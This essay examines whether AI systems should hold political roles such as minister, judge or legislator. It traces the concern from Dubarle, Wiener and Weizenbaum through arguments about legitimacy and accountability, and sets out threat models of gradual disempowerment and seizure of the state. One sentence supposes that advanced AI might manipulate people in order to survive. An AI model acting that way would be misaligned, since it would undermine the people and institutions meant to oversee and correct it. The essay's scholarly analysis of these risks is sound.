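# Giving political roles to AI: the dystopian risks, and whether collective choice can avoid them

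## Political roles, delegation and the two opposing claims

Many public authorities now use artificial intelligence to sort applications, flag suspicious tax returns or draft letters. A smaller and more disputed group of proposals would give AI systems a political role, meaning a position that carries public power, such as legislator, minister, mayor, judge or senior official. Some would have the system only advise the person who holds the post, while others would let its output decide the matter. Either way, the office-holder delegates to software, meaning that she hands it a task or decision to handle on her behalf, as a minister does when she leaves a file to her deputy.

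Supporters of giving AI political roles mostly start from complaints about human politicians: officials take bribes, voters distrust the parties, a parliament can pass more text in a year than any member could read, and ministers run departments whose subject they never studied. These complaints call for different amounts of delegation. An AI can help a member of parliament get through nine hundred pages of amendments without having a vote. The anti-corruption case pushes towards removing the human veto, because an official who may overrule the machine can be bribed to do so. Albania's government cited corruption when it named Diella, an AI system, as minister for public procurement in 2025. Even without a human veto, whoever writes the machine's scoring rules can still take a bribe.

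### The kinds of political role

A public tender, in which a government invites firms to bid for a contract, involves most kinds of public power. Suppose a health ministry wants to build a hospital. The legislature has already written the procurement law, which sets who may bid and what may count in a bidder's favour. The minister makes the executive decision to build a hospital in this city, at this price, rather than a road somewhere else. Officials handle the administration by checking that the bids are complete and applying the published criteria. If a losing firm complains, a judge or a review board adjudicates.

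An AI system could take on any of these roles, but the stakes differ. Administrators apply rules that other people made, so an auditor can check a score against the criteria. There are no such criteria for checking the choice between a hospital and a road. Adjudicators also apply rules, but the parties before them have a claim to a hearing and to reasons, and adjudication is also the check on everyone else. An appeal is worth very little if the AI system that hears it is a copy of the one that scored the bids.

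The boundaries are also imperfect, because a criterion like "quality of design" leaves somebody to decide what quality means. A programmer at a software firm who turns it into a number is making a small piece of public policy, probably without noticing.

### From decision support to decision authority

Six firms bid for the hospital contract, and each submits a 400-page file. In the first year, the ministry's AI system only summarises the files. The official reads the summaries, opens the originals when she wants to, and decides. This is decision support, meaning AI output that a human office-holder may accept or reject. The system already has some influence on the result, because if a summary leaves out a bidder's record of late delivery, that record won't affect the decision unless someone goes back to the file.

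The next year the system scores and ranks the bids, and the official signs. How much control she has depends on things the procurement law may never mention. She may have no time to read the bids. She may have to write a justification when she departs from the ranking but not when she follows it. If she departs from it and the hospital roof leaks, she alone takes the blame. An official in that position may well end up signing every ranking unread. In practice, though not in law, the system then has decision authority, meaning its output settles the matter.

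In the third year, the ministry stops signing off on the decision and the system awards the contract itself, so it now has decision authority in law as well as in practice. The news would report that change, but most of the power may have moved to the system a year earlier, without a vote or an announcement. Philosophers use the word "algocracy" for rule in which algorithms make public decisions or effectively determine them. "Effectively" covers cases like the second year of this tender, when the ministry still signed.

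Outsiders could tell real decision support from nominal support using a test that Buchanan (1976) drew from Weizenbaum's book in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*. Under this test, which Weizenbaum gives only obliquely, a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and is both able and willing to override it. Buchanan added that a program becomes less dangerous in anyone's hands if it can show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. For the tender, this means that the official can explain why one firm beat another without citing the score. An override button lets her reject the program's decision, but her willingness to use it depends on her workload and her career.

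Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist, was writing about programs of the 1970s. The test is harder to pass with the language models behind current AI systems. Berry (2024) notes in *Judging Computation* that their reasoning is often opaque, partly because outsiders cannot see the training data and partly because the processing is hard to follow. These models are also far more useful than the earlier programs. A current system can read all six files, write a plausible comparison and work through a long task without a person involved at each step, so technical difficulty no longer limits a ministry to using AI for summaries.

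### Where the worry comes from

The idea of a governing machine is about as old as the electronic computer. On 28 December 1948, *Le Monde* published a review of Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, who wrote about a *machine à gouverner* (governing machine). Wiener, an American mathematician, had set out a common theory of control in animals and machines. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, notes that the book had come out two months earlier and that France did not yet have a single real computer.

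*Règne machinal* (2021), by Pièces et main d'œuvre, reprints in full Dubarle's argument that a machine could collect information on production and markets, combine it with the average psychology of the population, and work out how a situation will probably develop. He compared politics to a game in John von Neumann's mathematical sense, though one with incomplete rules and many players. A state with such a machine, he argued, would be the best-informed player in every part of the game and the sole coordinator of all the partial decisions. Just by playing well, without violence from outside the game, it could force everyone else to choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan. Dubarle gave as a motive that the machine might make up for the plain inadequacy of politicians and their customary apparatus, "for good or for ill".

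Dubarle then raised the difficulty that people react to predictions and policies, so the rules of the game change while the machine is calculating. His example was the Gallup poll's failure in that year's American election. As far as he could see, the predictions would be stable only if most players were ignorant enough for skilled players to exploit, or were willing to leave their decisions to a privileged few. On this view, the machine can work only if some people dominate others, and a well-meaning government that wanted accurate predictions would have a reason to make its citizens more predictable. Dubarle offered no proof that these are the only two conditions. By 1950, as Triclot recounts, he was telling readers of the review *Esprit* that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

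Wiener quoted the article at length and replied to it in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a book for general readers that he later revised. He thought the machine was far too crude to take control by itself, but he feared that a person or group would use such machines to increase their control over everybody else, or that leaders would govern by techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He thought both sides in the Cold War were already making policy in something like this mechanical way, though no single machine was making it.

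Wiener also distinguished two ways a decision-making machine can go wrong. A machine that cannot learn follows its instructions literally. A tender system told to minimise price will pick the lowest bidder, even one that will go bankrupt halfway through the building work. A machine that learns will not necessarily decide as its owners would have, or in a way they could accept. If it is trained on a ministry's past awards, it might learn to prefer the firms the ministry used to favour. Whoever passes a problem to either machine stays responsible for the outcome. Wiener extended the point to offices, armies and corporations, which he called machines of flesh and blood. This makes it harder to draw a simple contrast between human and automated government, since a citizen who faces a rigid bureaucracy already faces something like a machine.

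Wiener thought people learn from fairy tales that a djinnee found in a bottle had better be left there. This is an early version of the view that some applications should go unexplored, though he did not hold it consistently. Buchanan quotes a later book in which Wiener wanted to give man the things that are man's and the computer the things that are the computer's, which is a division of labour rather than a ban.

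The fullest case for a ban came from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user typed. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) relates that he was startled at how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and may even get some of them right, but argued that they "ought not be given such tasks" because they reach their results on bases that no human being should accept. SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises the distinction behind this argument. Deciding is computation, which can be programmed, while choosing comes from judgment, which includes things like compassion.

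The passage that Berry quotes contains two different positions. The first is that the bases on which computers make decisions are "always and necessarily" unacceptable, which no technical progress could change. The second, a few lines later, is that nobody has ways of making computers wise *now*, so nobody should *now* give them tasks that demand wisdom. A reader who accepts only the second, weaker position has to reconsider the question each time the systems improve.

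Buchanan reconstructed the book's argument in three steps: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons; computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot describe all of human experience; therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of, and empathy for, human problems. His best objection to the first step is that people sometimes want to be treated as anonymous units, as in voting. The hospital tender is another case, since a bidder has good reason to prefer an assessor who does not know the bidders' family connections. Weizenbaum's argument is therefore much stronger against an AI judge that sentences a defendant than against an AI system that scores sealed bids. Buchanan also complained that, if pushed to the limit, the view implies that the worst human decision-maker is preferable to the best possible program.

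### The two claims

Two claims have come out of this history, and people who argue about AI in government tend to run their parts together.

- Claim A: delegating political power to AI systems carries a dystopian trajectory within it, so people should leave some applications unexplored.
- Claim B: someone will pursue those applications anyway.

Claim A contains a moral claim and a causal claim. The moral claim is that humans ought to make certain public decisions even if a machine would make them better. It concerns legitimacy, meaning the right to rule, which is different from ruling well or being obeyed. A trial in which the AI system picks better hospital builders than the officials do would therefore not count against it. The moral claim could also be true even if delegation never spread beyond one ministry.

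The causal claim is that once an AI system has a limited task, the next step becomes more likely and reversal harder, until a few people, or nobody in particular, control the state. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) describes a mechanism in which large systems grow by patching, and by the time they come into use, most of the original programmers have left and no one understands the whole. Decisions then follow rules that nobody knows explicitly, and nobody dares to change the rules for fear of breaking the system. Policy makers believe they are still deciding, and no human being answers for the result. In the ministry, this would be a scoring system with ten years of amendments and no official left who remembers how to score a bid by hand. A state of affairs that has become this hard to reverse is called lock-in.

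Weizenbaum's evidence was thin. He cited operating systems that he said everyone disliked and nobody could abandon, and military systems for war games and for target selection in Vietnam. Organisations do replace old software, at great expense, so it is too strong to say that they cannot. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French activist group, makes a version of the argument in its foreword with even thinner evidence. The group traces a progression from Dubarle's article through a 1980 warning about government databases to the digital passes of 2021, and concludes that it leads to enslavement unless people stop it. Three examples chosen in hindsight don't show that each step caused the next. The causal claim needs evidence about how often one step has led to the next, and about the cases where it did not.

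Even a well-supported causal claim would not be enough to justify leaving an application unexplored. It would also have to be true that stopping halfway is harder than never starting. If a ministry can reliably stop at using AI for summaries, the causal claim gives it no reason to refuse them.

Claim B combines a prediction with an excuse. The prediction is that some government, party or firm will build and use AI for political roles even if others decline. The excuse is that refusing is therefore pointless and taking part is not wrong, which philosophers discuss as the replaceability argument. Weizenbaum separated the two in 1972. He wrote that to call a technology inevitable, one must either believe that society has lost control of it or take the "thoroughly immoral position" that someone else will do it if I don't. The prediction can be true even if the excuse fails. For example, an official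 may expect her successor to switch on automatic awards, but that does not give her a reason to do it herself.

One of Weizenbaum's own examples counts against him on the prediction. Downes, an education writer, quotes him on the two kinds of application he wanted people to refuse: those that should disgust any civilised person, and those with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects. His example of the second kind was automatic speech recognition, which engineers built anyway. "Sorry Joe" is the reply to him in *And finally …*, a set of teaching slides from the University of St Andrews.

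Speech recognition is a poor guide to political roles, however. A firm can build and sell it without asking anyone, whereas an AI system becomes a minister only if a government appoints it, and a judge only if the law gives its rulings legal force. The "someone" who gives an AI system such a role must have the authority to do so, and appointing an AI minister in one country does not give any other country one. The appointment might still put pressure on other governments if the first gained an advantage from it.

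Inevitability is also a problem for people who hold Claim A. If no one can leave the trajectory, advice to hold back is useless, as people who hold Claim B argue. Restraint, a decision not to develop or use a technology when one could, makes sense only if the outcome is still open. Weizenbaum thought it was, and called the belief that technology decides for itself a self-fulfilling dream. Lucien Kalfon, the French civil-service graduate who wrote the 1980 warning, agreed that the outcome was open. He wrote that people who hide behind the machine abandon their freedom, and insisted that nothing was fated.

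## Whether an AI that governed well would govern rightly

Suppose the health ministry's AI system works well. It takes no bribes, the hospitals it commissions are sound, and in ten years no honest expert has found a ranking she would reverse. Suppose too that the system never gains a task the legislature did not mean to give it, so the causal half of Claim A does not apply. The legislature now considers letting the system, instead of the minister, decide whether to build a hospital in this city or a road somewhere else. If that would still be wrong, the reason can't be the quality of the system's decisions.

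Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, argues that nobody can settle whether an AI that governed well would govern rightly without first saying what makes democracy valuable. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of reasons for preferring democracy to rule by experts. Instrumental reasons concern consequences, for instance that expert rule would deepen inequality. Non-instrumental reasons hold whatever the consequences, for instance that imposing values on people is a form of domination. If an AI system were competent and honest, most of the instrumental reasons would no longer apply, so the moral case for democracy would have to rest on the non-instrumental ones.

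### Good results as a title to rule

The simplest argument for handing over the choice is short.

1. A government has the right to rule in so far as it produces good results.
2. An AI system would produce better results than elected politicians do.
3. So the AI system has the better right to rule.

Philosophers call people who accept the opening premise instrumentalists. They usually defend democracy because democracies tend to respect human rights, settle conflicts peacefully and become prosperous. Lechterman points out how conditional this support is. An instrumentalist can object that current AI systems are biased and easy to hack, or that advanced ones might manipulate people in order to survive, but all these defects might be fixed. Once they are, he argues, a consistent instrumentalist must see handing power to AI as a moral obligation. Some people already argue this way. Bentham's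 Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, wants AI systems to make most high-stakes decisions once they are aligned, coherent and well tested, provided they keep revising their values through moral reflection.

One well-known defence of democracy, that it gets better results, doesn't help here because the thought experiment assumes that the machine's results are better. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) reports Hélène Landemore's version of this defence, in which she argues that a diverse group that deliberates together will outperform individual experts, however capable.

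The premise that only results matter is easier to attack. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), argues that if it were true, a court could justify treating a witness cruelly whenever cruelty led to a more accurate verdict. Instrumentalists can answer that the witness's suffering is itself a bad outcome, and Danaher accepts that the line between outcome and procedure is fuzzy. But this answer weakens the case for automation. If bad treatment during a procedure counts as an outcome, then having no say in the procedure might count as one too, and the AI system's results may no longer be better.

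An AI can also be called "better" at governing only by some standard of value, and people vote partly because they disagree about that standard. For example, there are no agreed criteria for choosing between a hospital and a road, because the choice depends on how to weigh a commuter's time against a patient's shorter journey to a ward.

### The parallel with epistocracy

Epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, raises the same issue with human experts in place of AI. Danaher sets out an argument for it that the philosopher David Estlund formulated as a challenge defenders of democracy have to answer.

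1. There are standards, independent of any procedure, by which to judge public decisions.
2. In any society, some people know better than others which decisions meet those standards.
3. Procedures are more likely to be legitimate if those people hold sole or predominant authority.
4. So concentrating authority in a knowledgeable elite makes legitimate procedures more likely.

Estlund grants much of this but rejects the step from knowledge to authority. He argues that a procedure that coerces people must have a justification they can understand and could accept, and "she knows best" may not be one, even when it is true. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* credits Daniel Viehoff with a similar result, that one can deny experts political authority without doubting their expertise. The same reply applies to an AI system, which may be right about the hospital and still lack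 the standing to impose its decision.

Other objections to epistocracy apply less well to AI. Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, argues that epistocrats have no way of identifying the politically competent. Assuming a competent AI system removes that difficulty, but real citizens would face it again whenever a vendor claimed that its product had good political judgment. People may also suspect a human elite of helping its own friends and relatives, which an honest AI system would not have.

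Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, agrees that the usual objections may not apply to AI rule, but objects that it denies a people the chance of collective moral achievement. A country that argues for decades about child labour and finally votes to end it has achieved something, whereas citizens whose AI ruler ends it immediately have only received a better law. This is a loss, but it can hardly outweigh every gain in justice, because the children who work during those decades suffer for other people's achievement. The citizens might also claim some credit for having put the AI system in office.

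### A delegate for every citizen

Some proposals try to avoid the conflict between expertise and self-rule by having the AI act only on citizens' views. Their premises are that laws should follow what citizens themselves want, that elected representatives are a workaround for societies too large to meet in one place, and that software can now represent each person's views in every vote. If so, citizens could govern directly again.

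The physicist César Hidalgo presented the best-known version in a 2018 talk. His *Augmented Democracy* describes a "digital twin" that learns from a citizen's questionnaire answers and, if she agrees, from her reading and shopping, then predicts how she would vote on each bill. Users would store their own data, correct their twin when it guessed wrong, and choose its algorithm from an open market. Hidalgo thinks earlier experiments in direct democracy failed because people lack time and attention, which better communication doesn't give them. In Madrid, for example, residents could vote on how to spend about €30 million of public money, but only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes.

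Lechterman reads this as a plan to reduce or even replace the role of politicians. Hidalgo denies that he wants to replace present democracies and calls for unofficial experiments with non-binding results. Lavi's bolder proposal, in *One Person, One Bot* (2025), is to assign every citizen an AI agent as political delegate. Lavi presents this as a new democratic model that makes a return to direct democracy possible.

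The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, which favours AI delegates that deliberate, objects that a twin gives its owner no further say in how it represents her. This is unfair to Hidalgo's design, which lets her correct the twin, but a citizen who needs a twin because she can't follow hundreds of bills is unlikely to check hundreds of predictions.

Lechterman doubts that politicians merely transmit preferences. They also negotiate, recruit expertise and exercise judgment, which frees everyone else for other work. Direct democracy, automated or not, might favour citizens with more education and leisure. He is more critical of a related idea, Jamie Susskind's "data democracy", in which the data people generate throughout the day would supplement or replace their votes. Data on late-night scrolling and impulse purchases may reflect a person's vices more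 than her values. Some preferences, such as a wish to dominate others, arguably deserve no weight. Both schemes also neglect the public argument through which people learn which of their preferences they can defend.

Suppose, though, that every twin were perfect. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, explain why there might still be no collective will for a machine to read. Here is their example with the options renamed. Seven citizens rank a hospital, a road and a school:

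| Citizens | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | hospital | road | school |
| 2 | road | school | hospital |
| 1 | school | road | hospital |

If the option with the most first places wins, the hospital wins with four. Under the Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, the road wins by nine points to eight. Both rules are respectable and the data are complete, so whoever chooses the rule decides which project gets built.

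Revel and Pénigaud admit that ballots have the same defect, so the example alone gives no reason to prefer ballots. They prefer ballots because a voter can see how her ballot counts and that it counts the same as her neighbour's, and the neighbour can see this too. When a language model infers what people want from what they write, nobody can check whether it gave each of them equal weight. Revel and Pénigaud would therefore let AI syntheses of considered opinion inform a public debate by showing possible directions, but never bind a government.

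### Decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher's central argument concerns the same lack of understanding. He distinguishes two complaints about algorithmic government that people often run together. A procedure is *hidden* when the authorities collect and use data covertly, which is a matter of privacy and consent. It is *opaque* when its rationale lies beyond human understanding. The ministry could publish every bid and every line of code, and its awards might remain opaque. Danaher thinks opacity is at least as serious, for this reason:

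1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits participation and comprehension.
3. So that reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The staff know the purpose is efficiency, but no one can find a particular book without the computer. That is tolerable in a warehouse, but he argues that a citizen facing coercion must be able to scrutinise the factors behind a decision, though not every technical detail.

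Danaher does not conclude that governments should dismantle such systems. Understaffed tax agencies could use them to catch more evaders. He also takes seriously Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automation might protect minorities from human officials' implicit biases, though he notes that programmers can build in their own. He therefore looks for ways to keep the benefits without losing participation, but finds a problem with each approach.

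- Human review fails if the system is too complex to review. If only specialists can follow it, citizens end up deferring to the specialists, which is epistocracy again.
- Drugs or implants that improved ordinary people's reasoning might narrow the gap between citizens and experts, but a modest improvement would leave both far behind a system that handles billions of data points.
- "Sousveillance", in which citizens turn recording devices on the authorities, produces more data and no more understanding.
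- A personal AI assistant would come from some other expert, and people might simply obey it. In the human-computer chess teams that Danaher describes, top-ranked players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the machine too often. Merging human minds with the algorithms is speculative, and he doubts that the individual citizen would survive it in recognisable form.

He thinks legal review combined with enhancement is the most viable answer, though he is not very confident that it will arrive in time. His doubt about assistants also counts against personal delegates, since a citizen who accepts whatever her delegate negotiates has given up the participation the delegate was meant to restore.

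In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) disputes the link between opacity and illegitimacy. He argues that opacity delegitimises government because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public, not because it is objectionable in itself. Algorithmic decision-makers, he argues, do not seem to be subject to those constraints in the relevant sense. This may be right about the software, but the legislature that installs it still has duties to the citizens, and it cannot escape a duty to give reasons by appointing software that has no such duty.

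Danaher's second premise depends on the state of technology, which is a more awkward problem for his argument. Much of the argument would not apply to a system that could show its reasoning, as Buchanan wanted. Even then, citizens might fully understand a decision that they had no part in making.

### An equal say

Many democrats think having a part in governing is valuable for its own sake. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* summarises Thomas Christiano's version of this view, which requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways they can recognise. If giving some people more power marks them as wiser or worthier than the rest, this requirement implies that political power should be equal, even where a monarch or a committee of experts would govern better.

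Lechterman argues that even if democracy is valuable because it makes citizens social equals, that may not rule out an AI ruler. He imagines an "algocrat" that has read everything humans have digitised and governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good, consulting citizens' preferences when it thinks they matter. Nobody would dispute its intellectual superiority. It is not a person, has no continuing social relations with its subjects, and enjoys no privileges. A king's subjects live beneath another human being, but under the algocrat all humans equally lack power, so social equality seems to be preserved.

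One can reply that equal power is supposed to express respect for people's judgment, and that it expresses very little when no one has any power. But this is a different argument, about agency, which holds that people rule themselves under democracy, while something else rules them under an algocrat. Estlund doubts that democratic arrangements can, as such, keep people from being ruled against their will, and calls the attempt to show that they can a kind of Holy Grail. A citizen who votes against a new road and loses gets the road anyway, just as she might under an algocrat.

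Lechterman also considers a more modest reply, based on alienation. If laws don't come from citizens' own agency, citizens may be unable to see their social world as something they made, even when it serves them well. This reply holds even if the AI governs perfectly, because improving the laws doesn't make them the citizens' own. He is unsure how much weight it deserves. Many people might accept alienation in exchange for a large reduction in injustice, and in a 2021 survey he cites, 51 per cent of Europeans already backed replacing at least some politicians with AI.

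He concludes that if AI comes to secure better outcomes, the leading theories may leave democracy without a defence. One response would be to accept that democracy is becoming obsolete. He takes up the other, that its supporters need better arguments, perhaps ones that combine several values instead of relying on one. He doesn't recommend the algocrat, but he argues that the standard reasons for refusing it were reasons for refusing human rulers.

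### Someone who can answer for it

A better argument may come from what citizens can do *after* a decision.

1. People subject to coercive power are entitled to an office-holder whom they can question, blame and remove.
2. Citizens can switch off an AI system, but they cannot hold it to blame.
3. So an AI system should not hold public power on its own.

Revel and Pénigaud provide most of the support for the second premise. They argue that a language model produces plausible justifications for almost anything, so its explanations do not commit it to a position as a minister's do. Officials also lie and rationalise, but an official can be liable for what she did, and the principles she applies are supposed to mean something to her beyond being applied correctly.

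The town that lost the hospital might need someone to blame even if its ruler made no mistakes. A correct decision can still impose a serious loss, and the people who bear it have a claim to put their case to someone who could have chosen otherwise. The power to remove a ruler matters for a related reason. An elected official's authority is conditional because voters can withdraw it without proving that they know more than she does. Revel and Pénigaud fear that deference to a system people consider superintelligent would become unconditional, since nobody would feel qualified to resist it.

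The compromise of letting the system decide and holding the minister responsible satisfies the principle only if she can understand and reverse its decisions. Otherwise she is a scapegoat, like the official in the second year of the hospital tender. The accountability argument therefore allows AI to support decisions but not to have authority over them, even unofficially. The argument rests partly on what present systems are like, so its second premise would need to be reconsidered if a future AI were a moral agent that citizens could properly blame.

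### Who ends up with the power

Removing a ruler also requires that somebody else keep some power. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, published on Schneier on Security in December 2025, the security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argue that AI in democratic settings should decentralise power and strengthen individual human actors, rather than automate the decisions of a central authority.

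The same software can pass or fail depending on who controls it and what it is used for. Schneier and Sanders accept a judge choosing her own AI tool to help interpret a statute, but worry about one company's product spreading through the whole judiciary. A legislator's tool passes if she alone controls it and it helps turn her principles into a bill, but fails if it writes the party leadership's instructions into law. Their example from government agencies is an American programme that pays vendors for using AI to reject requests for "wasteful" medical services. They note that the same technology could speed up approvals instead, so the policy deserves as much scrutiny as the technology.

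Lechterman's algocrat fails the test outright. Personal delegates appear to pass, but they may not if many of them run on the same company's model, which is presumably why Hidalgo wants an open market of algorithms. The test works less well as a complete standard. Bidders for a hospital contract may reasonably prefer one published scoring rule to twenty officials with twenty private assistants, and a decision can be unfair to the person it coerces even when power is equally distributed. The arguments about equality and accountability are also needed to explain why concentrated power would be wrong even if it never did any harm.

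### The moral claim with the facts granted

If an AI system governed well, explained itself to anyone who asked, and belonged to no company, Danaher's objection and the worries about vendors would lose most of their force. But even a perfect record of good decisions would not give the system the authority to decide for others. Installing it over people who had not authorised it, or who could not dismiss it, would wrong them even if every law it made was an improvement.

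This moral objection does not justify a ban. Citizens might vote the system into office for a fixed term, with a human minister who could overrule it and who answered for the results. They could still regard their laws as partly their own work, and it is hard to say whom the arrangement would wrong. The objection is also stronger for some roles than for others. It is strongest where the choice depends on contested values and, like Weizenbaum's argument, applies more to an AI judge than to software that scores sealed bids. Even where the objection is strong, a person who thinks present injustices are grave enough could accept the loss of self-rule as the lesser evil, and none of these arguments proves her wrong.

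So the moral claim supports limits on binding authority, a weaker conclusion than Claim A. It is no reason to leave Hidalgo's unofficial experiments untried. To justify leaving an application unexplored, one would also have to show that people who lent out their power might be unable to take it back, which is a factual question.

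## How delegation could cost people control of the state

A legislature that puts an AI system in office can legally remove it by passing another law. The causal half of Claim A is that people may still be unable to get their power back. In one version, a state that runs on software needs its citizens less and slowly stops serving them, without anyone planning it. In another, a few people use obedient software to take over the state. Either outcome would matter far more if it were permanent, and some researchers think AI could keep a regime in place for longer than any human institution has lasted.

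### States that stop needing their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments serve people for two reasons, and only one of them is easy to see. Citizens can vote, sue and protest. The state also can't run without them, because somebody has to pay the taxes, staff the offices and guard the palace. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. States mostly do things that people want, partly because citizens press them to and partly because they depend on citizens' taxes, labour and cooperation.
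2. AI systems could replace people as the source of revenue and as officials, soldiers and police.
3. A state that depends on people less has less reason to serve them, and they have less leverage over it.
4. The economy and culture would be drifting the same way, so people could not count on either to pull the state back.
5. So people could lose control of the state without anyone having seized it.

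This is gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over institutions through many small replacements of people by AI.

A government that relies on income tax gains when its citizens are healthy, educated and in work. A new hospital, for example, partly pays for itself because patients who recover go back to paying tax. If AI firms supply most of the revenue, the hospital is only an expense. Police and soldiers also restrain a government, because they can refuse orders, and a ruler who mistreats their families risks a mutiny. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated surveillance and weapons to weaken both restraints, and to let a government break up a protest before it grows large enough to matter. They also worry that AI systems could draft and interpret so much of the law that citizens could not use it without AI systems of their own.

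Governments have ordinary reasons to take these steps. Software may cost less than officials, rival states are adopting it, and it doesn't build a personal following or object to orders on grounds of conscience. This is a problem for people who support AI officials as a cure for corruption, because software that doesn't take bribes may also fail to leak documents or refuse to sign orders when a human official would.

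The fourth step in the argument is that one part of society can't be relied on to correct another. Suppose automation puts many people out of work. The government could tax AI firms and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. People would rely more on the state's good behaviour just as it had less reason to behave well. Rules against manipulative AI-made media have a similar drawback, since they give officials more say over what citizens read. Meanwhile, AI firms can spend their profits on lobbying.

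People could lose control of the state without it looking like tyranny. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, crime and petty corruption fall, services improve and elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. In the severe outcome, people struggle to meet basic needs. The argument is based on how these changes could happen, because there are no automated states to study.

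One reply is that rights don't depend on usefulness. Retired people and full-time carers pay little income tax, yet democracies let them vote and treat them in hospital. Courts can also stop an automated programme, and Australia abandoned Robodebt, its automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, after a legal challenge. Voting and courts do restrain states, and *Gradual Disempowerment* may understate how far they do so on their own. But pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work, and court orders work only if officials carry them out. It is therefore hard to know how well voting and courts would protect people in a state that needed almost nobody's work.

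The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will spread as electricity and the internet did, and that its largest effects will take decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly even when a technology improves quickly. They distinguish a system's capability from the power people choose to give it, and they think people can keep control by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and restricted permissions. They also expect poorly controlled AI to be bad for business, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose to companies that don't.

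This disagreement is about whether oversight saves institutions more money than it costs, and the answer probably varies. A firm loses customers when its AI system makes expensive mistakes, but taxpayers can't switch to another tax office. Some rulers would also see weak oversight as an advantage. The argument from business incentives is therefore weaker for the state than for the market. The argument that adoption will be slow is stronger, although gradual disempowerment was never supposed to be fast. Slow adoption gives people time to notice what is happening, but it is unclear whether they would act.

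Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would resist. He objects to scenarios in which every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, he argues, people have fought over new technologies and changed their course. Citing a book by Roland on war and technology, he compares an invention to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through. People also act on what they expect to happen. For example, depositors who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Widespread fear of automated government could therefore change the outcome long before such a government existed.

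This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that economic pressure would spread into politics and culture and wear down resistance. But they show only that resistance would be difficult. Jedlička is right that difficult resistance sometimes succeeds, and that assuming it will fail requires a reason. He doesn't show that it would succeed here, and he says his historical analogies only illustrate recurring patterns. His alternative isn't very comforting either, as he expects that the anticipation of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

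### What oil states suggest

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten a ruler's hold on power. The first reason is weaker in a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Such states often serve their citizens worse than states with varied economies do, a pattern that economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect labour-replacing AI to have a similar but stronger effect on governments that live on taxes from AI firms, because oil eventually runs out and an oil state still needs human soldiers and clerks.

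They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's, and they say a shift towards figures like these would show the curse taking hold. But Norway is an odd example to use as a warning. By their own account, it has put its oil money into a fund worth over $300,000 per person and is a great success, because it had a stable democracy and a competent bureaucracy before it found the oil.

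Even among dictatorships, the same income can lead to very different results. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that such differences arise because rulers share the wealth when they fear revolt. If so, citizens who contribute no revenue can still have leverage as long as they can threaten the government. Drago and Laine doubt that this leverage would survive AI surveillance and autonomous drones, so their argument depends at least as much on who controls the police as on who pays taxes.

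Political scientists also disagree about whether oil harms democracy at all. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that earlier studies covered short periods and ignored lasting differences between countries. Using data going back to 1800, they found no sign that oil harmed democracy. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil's effect depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and non-producers became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, non-producers did so at more than twice the rate of producers, and at five times the rate when only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person were counted as producers.

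Their explanation is that before the 1970s a few foreign companies, known as the Seven Sisters, controlled the oil trade and kept most of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and rulers could use the income to cut taxes and reward supporters.

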